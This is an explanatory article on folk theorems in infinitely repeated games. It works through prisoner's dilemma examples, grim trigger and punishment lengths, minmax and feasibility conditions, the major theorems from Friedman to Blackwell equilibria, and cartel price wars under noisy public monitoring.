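# Folk theorems and cooperation in infinitely repeated games

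## What is a repeated game, and how can repetition make cooperation pay?

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base the next move on what happened before. Economists and political scientists use repeated games to study relationships in which no outside authority enforces a bargain, such as those between rival firms that set prices every week or between states that have signed a treaty. According to the folk theorems, the central results of the theory, roughly any combination of payoffs can arise from self-interested play when players care enough about the future, provided that each player gets at least what the others cannot take away. The possible outcomes include both steady cooperation and permanent hostility.

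A "folk" theorem is one that specialists pass around before anybody publishes it. Game theorists already knew the one about repeated games in the 1950s, according to Sorin (2023) in *Aumann and Game Theory*. He finds related ideas in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook and credits the mathematician Robert Aumann with the first explicit definition of an infinitely repeated game, in a 1959 paper. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Thomas Schelling, and repeated games were one of the main topics the committee mentioned.

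### One round, and a known number of rounds

Game theorists call the one-round game that the players face in every period the stage game. The running game is a prisoner's dilemma with small numbers. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and they receive these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
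| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

Repeating the game ten times does not lead to cooperation if both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both defect whatever happened earlier. Both know this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning carries back to round one. This way of solving a game from its end is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes that uses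 the same payoffs, adds that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game leads to defection in every round.

The unravelling depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. With two or more, the players can use the last round as a reward or a punishment. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, gives a two-round example with three actions. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate, but a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets 6. The stage game also has a good equilibrium, which gives each player 4, and a bad one, which gives each player 1. Suppose the players plan to cooperate in the first round, then play the good equilibrium if both did so and the bad one otherwise. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round and loses them 3 in the second, so players have no reason to cheat if they value second-round payoffs at least a third as much as first-round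 ones. They also have no reason to abandon the plan in the second round, because both possible outcomes are equilibria.

The running game has no such second equilibrium to offer. For cooperation to survive in it, the last round has to go.

### How players weigh the future

Suppose that play has no known end. A history is the record of what both players did in all earlier rounds, and a strategy is a rule that names an action for every possible history. The running example has four possible outcomes per round, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. A complete strategy covers all of them, including those that should never occur.

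Comparing infinite streams of payoffs also requires a common measure. The usual one uses the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away has weight δ², one three periods away has weight δ³, and so on. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, points out that δ can represent either patience or the probability that the game continues for another round. Under the second interpretation, the game is sure to end eventually, but the players never know whether the current round is the last. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9.

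A player's average payoff is the discounted sum multiplied by (1 − δ):

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ the payoff in the next period, and so on. The factor in front puts the result back on the scale of a single round, so that 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2. It also allows a convenient split. If the continuation value is the player's average payoff from the next period on, then

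average payoff = (1 − δ) × payoff now + δ × continuation value.

Nearly every argument about repeated games depends on this formula. A player tempted to cheat compares a gain in the first term with a loss in the second.

Economists disagree about whether an endless game is the right model for relationships that end. Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people generally perceive repeated games as endless, even short ones with a known last round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, find this hard to accept. They grant that the infinite model fits the cooperation people show in finitely repeated dilemmas, but it does little to explain why their behaviour typically changes near the end. The continuation-probability interpretation avoids most of this dispute because it requires only that the players be unsure when the game will end.

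### Threats that players would carry out

When a game has no last round, a player can make cooperation tomorrow depend on cooperation today. In the simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

Under grim trigger, a player defects forever once anyone has defected, including himself. Slantchev compares this with a naive version in which each player reacts only to the other's defections. Suppose both players use the naive version and player 2 defects in the first round. Player 1 will then defect forever. Player 2 has seen only cooperation from player 1, so under the naive rule he cooperates in round two and gets 0, then defects and gets 1 in each later round. His average payoff from round two on is δ. He would get a higher average, 1, by defecting in round two as well, so a sensible player would not follow the naive rule.

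Nash equilibrium does not rule out this flaw. If both players follow the naive rule, nobody ever defects, so the history that exposes the flaw never arises, and with enough patience neither player gains by deviating from the start. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring the strategies to be best responses to one another after every history, including histories that never occur when the players follow those strategies, so a threat counts only if the players would carry it out.

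Checking directly whether strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium would mean considering infinitely many possible deviations after each of infinitely many histories. The one-shot deviation principle simplifies this check. It states that strategies form such an equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by deviating for a single round and then returning to their strategy.

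The proof in the LSE notes and in Ali's has two steps. Suppose a plan of several deviations improves on the strategy by g. Because of discounting, everything beyond some distant date is worth less than g/2 to the player, who could return to the strategy from that date on and still come out ahead. This leaves a finite number of deviations. If the last one raises the player's payoff from that point on, it is a profitable single deviation. If it does not, the player can drop it without loss and check the one before. Because the whole plan is profitable, repeating this check must eventually find a deviation that is profitable by itself.

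Discounting rules out cases where a player can gain only by changing her choice in infinitely many periods, because it makes the far future negligible. For example, suppose one person chooses a or b in every period forever and gets 1 if she always picks a, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is a mistake, but no single switch to a improves her payoff, because she gains only by switching in every period.

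### When grim trigger works

For grim trigger in the running game there are two kinds of history to check.

If somebody has already defected, both players expect defection for ever. Cooperating for a round would bring 0 instead of 1 and change nothing afterwards, so nobody gains by it. If nobody has defected yet, staying with the strategy gives 2 in every round, while a single defection brings 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation holds if

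2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9 the defector ends up with an average of 1.2 and regrets it. At δ = 0.4 he gets 2.2, and the threat fails.

If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a δ of 1/2 means the relationship lasts two rounds on average. Two players in that position can sustain full cooperation, while two players who know they will meet exactly a thousand times cannot. Cooperation depends less on how long the relationship lasts than on whether the players always have enough at stake in future rounds.

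Cooperation does not require an infinite horizon, as the two-round example showed, and Benoît and Krishna give a case in which an infinite horizon is not enough to sustain it. Their game pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and −3 to a lone cooperator. The discount factor starts above 1/2 and drifts down towards it, as slowly as one likes. When it is near 1/2, losing 2 in every future round is equivalent to losing about 2 today. If a lone defector gets 4, the immediate gain from defecting is also 2, and with a slow enough decline every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. If a lone defector gets 5, the gain is 3. Cooperation must then fail at some distant date, and the failure unravels back to the start, however slow the decline.

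### How long must a punishment last?

Grim trigger never forgives, and in the running game patient players do not need anything so severe. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. A deviator gains 1 today (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in each of the next k rounds (1 instead of 2). The threat deters if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough, because a loss of 1 tomorrow weighs less than a gain of 1 today for any δ below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.618, three if it is at least about 0.544, and four if it is at least about 0.519. As the number of rounds grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the value for grim trigger. Most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds, and punishing forever instead of for three rounds helps only players whose δ is between 0.5 and about 0.544.

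The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. They are, because a player who cooperates in a punishment round gets 0 instead of 1 and does not shorten the punishment.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs. One round of punishment fails here only because the temptation equals the loss from one punished round. If a lone defector got 2.5 instead of 3, the temptation would be half as large, and one round would be enough for any δ of at least 1/2. Shorter punishments become attractive once players can make mistakes, since under grim trigger one mistake ends cooperation for good. The best-known forgiving strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action.

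### Which payoffs are within reach

Cooperation in every round is only one possible arrangement. Two conditions mark out the others.

The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can obtain them by averaging over outcomes of the stage game. In the running game, the four payoff pairs (2, 2), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) are the corners of a quadrilateral, and every point in it is feasible. For instance, the players can average 1.5 each by letting a coin toss they both see decide who cooperates and who defects in each round.

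The payoffs must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible to their actions. In the running example, the worst one player can do to the other is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well, so the minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because he could do better by playing his best reply in every round.

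Here the minmax payoff equals the stage-equilibrium payoff, but this is not true in general, and in some games the punisher has to randomise to hold the other player to it. Slantchev has an example in which player 1 chooses among three rows. The top row pays him −2 if player 2 goes left and 1 if she goes right, the middle row swaps these payoffs, and the bottom row always pays 0. If player 1 can foresee her choice, he picks the row that pays 1. If she tosses a fair coin, the top and middle rows each give him −1/2 on average, so his best choice is the bottom row, which pays 0. Allowing her to randomise therefore lowers his minmax payoff from 1 to 0.

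Together, the two conditions leave a smaller four-sided region of payoffs in the running example, with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The players reach (2.5, 1) if they both cooperate in half the rounds and only player 2 cooperates in the other half. Player 1 cannot average more than 2.5. Slantchev's notes mistakenly give the limit as 3, which would leave player 2 with 0, when player 2 could get at least 1 by always defecting.

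The region includes its worst corner, (1, 1). Both players defecting in every round, whatever has happened before, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every discount factor, since neither gains by cooperating with an opponent who always defects. Repetition adds equilibria without removing any, so Sorin distinguishes enabling cooperation, which the folk theorem does, from enforcing it, which he calls "an altogether different requirement". He and Aumann proved an enforcement result in 1989, but only for two-player games in which the players' interests coincide, and with limits on how much of the past the players' strategies can use.

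Everything so far assumes perfect monitoring, in which everyone observes all past actions and so sees any defection. Under public monitoring, everyone observes the same noisy signal of the actions. For example, two firms may both see the market price but not how much the other has sold. Under private monitoring, each player observes a noisy signal that the others do not see, so the players may not agree on whether anyone has defected.

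## Which outcomes can be sustained when every action is observed?

In the running game, patient players can sustain (2, 2) with grim trigger and (1, 1) by always defecting. According to the folk theorems, they can also sustain nearly every other feasible and individually rational payoff pair, including pairs that give one player barely more than permanent defection would.

One possible bargain favours player 2. Before each round, both players see the same random draw. With probability 45%, it prescribes that player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, and with probability 55%, that both cooperate. Player 1 averages 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, and player 2 averages 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.45. If either departs from the prescribed action, both defect forever.

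Whichever way the draw falls, player 1 can gain 1 by defecting, since he gets 1 instead of 0 or 3 instead of 2. Afterwards he gets 1 per round instead of an average of 1.1. He keeps to the bargain if

(1 − δ) × 1 ≤ δ × 0.1,

which means δ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.909. Player 2 is tempted only in the rounds where she has to cooperate, and she would lose 1.45 in every later round, so a δ of about 0.41 is enough for her. The bargain depends on the patience of the exploited player, who has the least to lose. With this arrangement, the required δ approaches 1 as his share falls towards 1.

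### Threats of permanent punishment

In the oldest folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a Nash equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than his minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state this result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The players follow a plan that yields those payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold him to his minmax payoff forever. A sufficiently patient player loses more from this punishment than he gains by departing, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

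The equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Holding a player to the minmax payoff can hurt the punishers more than it hurts him, so they may prefer not to punish. The running example does not have this problem, because players punish by defecting, which they would do anyway.

James Friedman turned this observation into a general theorem in 1971. If the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the stage game does are subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs. The players can respond to any deviation by playing that equilibrium forever, and nobody gains by deviating from it. In the running game, this covers every feasible payoff pair that gives both players more than 1, so Friedman's theorem is already the full folk theorem for that game.

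In other games, a stage equilibrium may give a player well above the minmax payoff, so the threat of returning to it can fail to sustain some outcomes that give every player more than the minmax. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two firms that choose how much to produce. In the Stackelberg outcome, one firm commits to a large output and the other adapts to it. The second firm typically earns less than in the stage equilibrium, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium would not deter it from deviating. To sustain such outcomes, the players need a harsher punishment and a reason to carry it out.

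### Players who do not discount

Two early solutions assumed that players do not discount future payoffs. Aumann and Shapley had long-running international rivalries in mind in *Long-term competition*, which they wrote in 1976 but did not publish until 1994. Ariel Rubinstein found the same main theorem around 1976.

Without discounting, the sum of a player's payoffs may be infinite, so streams of payoffs have to be ranked another way. Under the limit of means, a player cares only about the long-run average payoff per round, which no finite number of rounds can change. The others can punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out his gain and then return to the original plan, without lowering their own averages. Under this criterion, every feasible payoff combination that gives each player at least the minmax is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff.

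Players who ignore any finite stretch of time also ignore one-time gains, so *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) uses a stricter measure. Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed positive amount.

The overtaking criterion and the long-run average give different results at the edge of the region in the running game, whose payoffs Rubinstein also uses as an example. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/2, which gives them 1 and 2.5 on average. If player 1 defects once, he expects 2 in that round. Afterwards, the worst player 2 can do is hold him to 1 per round, which he was already getting. Even then, his expected total stays 1 higher than if he had kept cooperating. He therefore defects under the overtaking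 criterion, but the gain doesn't change his long-run average.

Under the overtaking criterion, the payoff a player gives up while punishing also counts. Rubinstein's players accept this loss because refusing would bring them a longer punishment. Suppose a punishment has m rounds left and a player breaks it off. Let R be the most he can gain per round by doing so, and L the amount he loses in each round of his own punishment. The others then punish him for just over m × R/L rounds. Anyone who refuses to take part in that punishment faces a still longer one, and so on without limit. With these threats, any constant outcome that gives every player strictly more than the minmax can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

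### Why longer punishments fail under discounting

One might expect very patient players to behave almost like players who do not discount at all. Fudenberg and Maskin use a small game to show that Rubinstein's method does not carry over. Each player acts mildly or harshly, and harshness hurts both of them:

| | Other is mild | Other is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Harsh** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

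A player whose opponent is harsh can get 0 by staying mild, so the minmax payoff is 0. Suppose the players aim for an average of 0.1 each by both being mild in 55% of rounds and both harsh in the rest. This payoff is low, but the folk theorem still applies because it is above the minmax payoff.

A player who is mild in a harsh round gains 1. Without discounting, the other player must hold him to a payoff of 0 instead of 0.1 for at least ten rounds to cancel this gain. The punisher loses 2 in each of those rounds, so he must himself be threatened with at least 219 rounds of punishment to make him go through with it. Enforcing that threat requires another threat of at least 4,608 rounds.

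With discounting, this chain of threats eventually fails. At δ = 0.99, losing 0.1 in every future round is equivalent to losing less than 10 today, while a player who punishes for ten rounds loses about 20. Raising δ only delays the point at which the chain fails, and Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no δ below 1 prevents it.

One solution for two players is to punish both after any deviation. Each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it restarts.

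In the example, one round of mutual harshness is enough. A player entering the punishment gets −1 now and an average of 0.1 afterwards, which is worth

−(1 − δ) + 0.1δ.

If he is mild instead, he gets 0 in this round and faces the same punishment in the next. He therefore has no reason to avoid the punishment as long as it is worth at least 0 to him, which requires δ ≥ 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The same δ deters the original deviation, which gains 1 in one round and loses 1.1 in the next.

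In any two-player game, the punishment must last enough rounds to cancel the gain from deviating, but few enough that the punishment and the return to the plan are together worth more than the minmax payoff. If the punishment is too long, a player would rather keep deviating. For any target that pays both players more than the minmax, a suitable number of rounds exists once δ is high enough. So the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium in every two-player game.

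### Three or more players

With three players, mutual punishment may be impossible because the action that hurts one player may help another, and the folk theorem can then fail. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each of three players chooses between two actions, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

The minmax payoff is 0, since any two players can hold the third to it by choosing different actions. But every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4, however patient the players are. At least two players choose the first action with probability at least 1/2, or at least two choose it with probability at most 1/2. In either case, two players each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2, so the third gets at least 1/4 by choosing it too.

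Now let a be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. In the first round of that equilibrium, somebody can secure at least 1/4 by deviating, and the continuation cannot be worth less than a. For the equilibrium to hold, therefore,

a ≥ (1 − δ) × 1/4 + δa,

which gives a ≥ 1/4. (If no equilibrium attains the lowest value exactly, the same argument works for equilibria that come arbitrarily close to it.)

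The three players in this game have identical interests, so nobody can punish one of them without hurting all three, or reward the punishers separately. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players the set must be a solid body, but in the matching game it is a line.

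Their proof uses rewards. Choose a point inside the region of individually rational payoffs at which every player gets somewhat less than at the target. Full dimensionality leaves room around this point, so for each player j there is a variant that gives j the same amount and everyone else a small bonus ε. The strategies then have three phases:

- In phase A, everyone plays the actions that yield the target payoffs.
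- If player j deviates, phase B begins, and the others hold j to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds.
- In phase C, everyone plays the variant for player j from then on, so all except j collect the bonus.

If some player k deviates in phase B or C, phase B starts again with k as the player to punish.

To see why nobody deviates, suppose the minmax payoffs are 0. A player who deviates in phase A gets at most his highest stage payoff once, then nothing during phase B, and then the lower payoff of phase C. Fudenberg and Maskin make phase B long enough that the payoffs he misses outweigh his gain. The target of a punishment cannot gain by resisting, since he gets at most 0 in that round and delays the better payoffs to come. A punisher may lose a lot in each round of phase B, but only for a limited number of rounds. If he refuses to punish, he loses the bonus ε in every round of phase C.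 For any positive ε, this permanent loss outweighs the temporary one when δ is close enough to 1. Deviations in phase C are ruled out by the same reasoning as in phase A.

In Rubinstein's construction, players must enforce each punishment by threatening a longer one. Here the same bonus supports every punishment, so the punishments don't have to keep getting longer.

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) reports a small gap in this proof, which Peter Sorensen of MIT had pointed out, and describes a way to repair it. The proof assumes that there are always feasible payoffs below the target for every player, which is false if the target lies on the lower edge of the feasible set.

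They also replaced full dimensionality with a weaker condition, non-equivalent utilities, which requires that no two players have the same preferences over all outcomes and lotteries. Equivalently, no player's payoff can be obtained from another's by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If three players divide a fixed sum, for example, their payoffs lie on a plane, so full dimensionality fails, but the folk theorem still holds because no two players have the same preferences.

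The proof requires only that each player have a punishment that is worse for him than the punishments meant for the others. Abreu and colleagues show that such punishments exist exactly when no two players have equivalent utilities, setting aside players who are indifferent between all outcomes. This condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

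Quan Wen proved how much of the result still holds when some players do share the same interests. He replaces the minmax with what he calls the effective minmax. As Benoît and Krishna explain it, the other players try to hold down the payoffs of a whole group with equivalent utilities, and whichever member of the group is best placed to respond does so. In the matching game, all three players belong to one group, and they keep payoffs lowest by tossing fair coins. Any of them can then still get 1/4, so the effective minmax is 1/4, the lower limit that Fudenberg and Maskin found.

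### The harshest punishment at a given discount factor

The theorems so far assume that players are patient enough. To determine which outcomes players with a particular δ can sustain, one has to know how severe an equilibrium punishment can be. Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that one need only consider strategies known as simple penal codes.

A simple penal code consists of the intended path of play and one punishment path for each player. Whenever player i deviates from any of these paths, play moves to the start of i's punishment path, regardless of how he deviated or what happened before. The code is optimal if each punishment path gives the punished player his lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. An optimal code can sustain any path that players can sustain in a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium, because replacing a threat with a worse one never makes deviating more attractive.

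In the running game, permanent defection gives both players 1, the lowest payoff any equilibrium can give them. It is therefore the optimal penal code, and no punishment deters deviations better than grim trigger at any δ.

In the game of mild and harsh actions, the players can reach the lower limit of 0 with a stick-and-carrot punishment. If δ = 0.9, both players are harsh after a deviation, and after each harsh round they switch to mild forever with probability 1/9. Any new deviation restarts the punishment. A player loses 1 in each harsh round and expects just enough from the later mild rounds to bring the average to 0. Permanently repeating the stage equilibrium would instead give the player 1.

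In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) generalise this construction. If each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that pays them exactly their minmax, then the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are identical at that δ. Players can then use credible threats to sustain any payoff they could sustain with empty ones. This is immediately true in the running game. In other games, it is true for every δ above some threshold below 1 if the point at which everyone gets their minmax lies inside the feasible set and each player has an action that pays them less than their minmax while the others are punishing them.

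### Punishers who have to randomise

Sometimes the punisher can hold a player to his minmax only by randomising, as in the three-row game described earlier, where player 2 had to toss a coin. This creates a problem when players see actions but not the probabilities behind them. If one of the two actions gives player 2 a higher payoff, she may choose it every time, and player 1 cannot tell from a single round whether she tossed the coin.

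Fudenberg and Maskin solve this in the 1986 paper by adjusting what follows the punishment. They reduce a punisher's payoffs in phase C by the equivalent of what she gained by choosing more profitable actions during phase B. She is then indifferent between the actions she is supposed to mix, so she is willing to mix them as prescribed. If she chooses an action that should have probability zero, the others see it and punish her. Since the gains last only a few rounds and phase C lasts forever, the adjustments are small for patient players and fit inside the space that full dimensionality provides.

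### Doing without a shared random draw

The bargain in the running game used a random draw that both players could see. Most of the proofs also rely on such draws, called public randomisation, to reach payoffs between those of the pure outcomes. Public randomisation is convenient, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* that firms might have to communicate to arrange it, which antitrust law may forbid.

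The players can instead alternate between outcomes in a fixed cycle. In a cycle of twenty rounds, player 2 exploits player 1 in nine and both cooperate in eleven. The order matters because player 1 must be willing to continue at every point in the cycle. If the nine bad rounds come in one block, he needs a δ of about 0.983 to continue at the start of the block. If the players spread them as evenly as possible, about 0.95 is enough. The average payoffs also differ slightly from 1.1 and 2.45 because earlier rounds carry more weight.

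The players can achieve the target payoffs exactly by choosing the order of cooperation and exploitation to suit δ. Let w be the average payoff player 1 is due from the current round on, with an initial value of 1.1. After a round in which player 2 exploits him, he is due w/δ. After a round of mutual cooperation, he is due (w − 2(1 − δ))/δ. He will not defect as long as the amount due from the next round on is at least 1/δ. So both players cooperate whenever he would then be due at least 1/δ, and player 2 exploits him otherwise.

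This rule gives exactly (1.1, 2.45) for every δ from 0.75 up. At δ = 0.9, player 2 exploits player 1 in the first, third and fifth rounds, and both cooperate in the second, fourth, sixth and seventh. The random draw failed at this δ because it left player 1 expecting only 1.1 after every round. The fixed order puts a bad round first, so the remaining rounds are always worth slightly more than that to player 1. At δ = 0.55, a single bad round followed by permanent cooperation gives the same payoffs, because the first round has a weight of exactly 0.45.

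The same idea works in general, although the proof is harder. Sylvain Sorin showed in 1986 that patient players can reproduce any feasible payoff exactly with a sequence of pure outcomes. But parts of such a sequence may be so bad that a player would rather take the minmax. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem in a 1991 paper that proved the folk theorem without public randomisation. Dasgupta and Ghosh later gave a simpler proof that also yields a computable bound on δ. They look for a set of payoffs in which every point can be split into a pure outcome today and a continuation payoff that is still in the set. Continuation payoffs can then stay in the set forever, so if the whole set lies above the minmax, they never fall below it.

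### Players who differ in patience

When players have different discount factors, they can trade payoffs over time. The less patient player takes more at the start, and the more patient player takes more later. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that such trades can give two players payoffs outside the feasible set of the stage game.

In the running game, suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 and player 2 has one of 0.95. Player 1 exploits player 2 in the first round, both cooperate from then on, and any deviation triggers permanent defection. Player 1 averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, and player 2 averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. No mixture of stage outcomes gives both of them that much, since player 2 can get at most 1.2 when player 1 gets 2.4. These strategies are still an equilibrium. Player 2 accepts 0 rather than 1 in the first round to get 2 rather than 1 in every later round,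 and player 1 is patient enough to cooperate after the first round.

Lehrer and Pauzner considered only two players, used public randomisation and held the players' relative patience fixed. Dasgupta and Ghosh dropped these restrictions. With suitably chosen discount factors, the players can reach any combination of payoffs inside the smallest rectangular box that contains all the pure outcomes. In the running game, that is every pair of payoffs strictly between 0 and 3. Not all of these are equilibrium payoffs, because each player must also be willing to continue at every stage.

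When patient players have the same discount factor, the stage game alone determines which payoffs they might reach. Players with different discount factors might also reach payoffs outside this set.

### Strategies that work for every high discount factor

A player may not know δ exactly, especially if it stands for the chance that the relationship continues. Grim trigger doesn't require an exact value, since it works in the running game for every δ of at least 1/2. Compensating punishers who randomise is more sensitive to δ, because compensation that makes a punisher exactly indifferent at δ = 0.95 will generally fail to do so at 0.96.

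Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study which outcomes can still be sustained if a single set of strategies must be an equilibrium at all sufficiently high discount factors, even when these differ between players. They call such a set of strategies a Blackwell equilibrium, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced a similar requirement for decisions by a single person.

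The main step concerns players who randomise. A player who randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them, so the difference between the resulting payoffs is zero. This difference is a power series in δ, whose first term is the difference in the current round and whose later terms are the differences in later rounds. If the series is zero over a whole interval of δ, all its coefficients must be zero. The two actions must therefore give the player the same payoff in the current round, and future rewards cannot make up for a difference.

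This limits how harshly players can punish. In one of the paper's examples, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing two actions equally, but one of those actions always pays her more, so she would never be indifferent in the current round. The harshest mixture that meets the new requirement holds player 1 to 3/4, and the harshest single action holds him to 1. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem in which this adjusted minmax, 3/4 in this example, replaces the usual one, provided the set of payoffs above it has full dimension.

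All of Friedman's equilibria survive, as do the payoffs they sustain in the running game and the bargain worth (1.1, 2.45). If player 1 is willing to follow a fixed sequence at δ = 0.9, he is also willing to follow it at any higher δ, although his average payoff will differ somewhat.

The requirement is much more restrictive when players see only noisy signals. Under public monitoring without a shared random draw, players in almost every game must use either pure actions or an equilibrium of the stage game after each public history. Randomising requires indifference, but two actions that give the same payoff today usually lead to different signals, and the future depends on those signals, so a player cannot remain indifferent at every δ. A folk theorem still holds if the signals let players tell statistically who deviated and a technical condition is met. The lower limit on a player's payoff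 is then the pure-action minmax or the player's worst stage-game equilibrium payoff, whichever is lower.

Losing randomisation can lower the players' payoffs even when they never need it for punishment. In one prisoner's dilemma that Cavounidis and colleagues work through, the signals barely change when a single player defects but change a great deal when both do. If the players occasionally defect at random, they can detect cheating more easily. This raises the best combined payoff for very patient players from 2 to about 2.08, but only if they know δ precisely.

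Under private monitoring, defection in every round can be the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. This is the case when every signal is possible after any actions and, once the actions are given, each player's signal carries no information about the other's. If player 2 follows a pure strategy that ignores past signals, player 1 learns nothing from his own signals about what she will do next. He will let his behaviour depend on them only if he is indifferent between the actions he would take after different signals. In the prisoner's dilemma he is never indifferent, because defecting always gives him a higher payoff in the current round. Hitoshi Matsushima had proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of this kind in 2004, but he used strategies adjusted to a known discount factor.

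## What does cooperation cost when actions are seen only through a noisy public signal?

Under perfect monitoring, patient players in the running example lose nothing by using grim trigger, because nobody defects and the punishment never starts. When players see only a noisy signal, punishment sometimes starts even though nobody has defected, which lowers their payoffs.

### Price wars without cheating

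Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members see only the market price, not one another's output. The price depends on total output and random demand, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict their output while the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all return to their stage-equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. A firm that produces more than its share earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm overproduces.

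Every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand and not cheating. They still start the price war, because each firm does best by producing its stage-equilibrium output when the others do. If the firms ignored low prices, overproducing would not risk a price war, so they would have no reason to restrict output.

In this model, price wars hold the cartel together. Economists had usually interpreted such price collapses as the breakdown of a cartel, and some concluded that regulators had no need to intervene in those markets. Green and Porter thought the model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s well. In their illustration, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. They concede that the model applies directly to few industries. For example, it assumes that firms choose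 only their output, so they cannot punish a suspected cheater without punishing everyone else.

The firms can lose less to price wars by restricting output less. Porter found that the most profitable cartel of this kind produces more than a monopolist would, because this reduces the temptation to cheat, so price wars can be fewer or shorter. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that firms using symmetric strategies can earn the highest possible profits with only two output levels and a division of prices into two sets.

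### The cost of false alarms

In the running game, we can calculate exactly how much the players lose because of the noise. Suppose both players see the same good or bad signal after each round and learn nothing more from their own payoffs. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability q if one defected. The players use a perfect public equilibrium, meaning that their strategies depend only on past public signals and form an equilibrium after every history of signals. Suppose also that both always choose the same action.

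Let v be the highest average payoff they can each get this way. A good signal can at best leave the continuation value at v. Let a bad signal lower it by L. A player who defects gains 1 in the current round and makes a bad signal more likely by q − p, so the threat deters defection if

δ(q − p)L ≥ 1 − δ.

Players who cooperate still lose L with probability p, so

v = 2(1 − δ) + δ(v − pL).

They do best with the smallest L that deters, which is (1 − δ)/(δ(q − p)). Substituting this gives

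v = 2 − p/(q − p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, each player gets about 1.67 instead of 2. The discount factor does not appear in the formula and only determines whether the players can make the threat. No equilibrium gives a player less than 1, so L can be at most v − 1, and the threat is large enough only if δ ≥ 5/6.

More patience does not reduce the loss from noise because the threatened punishment has to stay the same size. Defecting gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.3, so a bad signal must lower each player's payoff by the equivalent of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, today. Cooperating players run a 10% risk of this loss in every round, which reduces their expected payoff by 0.33 per round.

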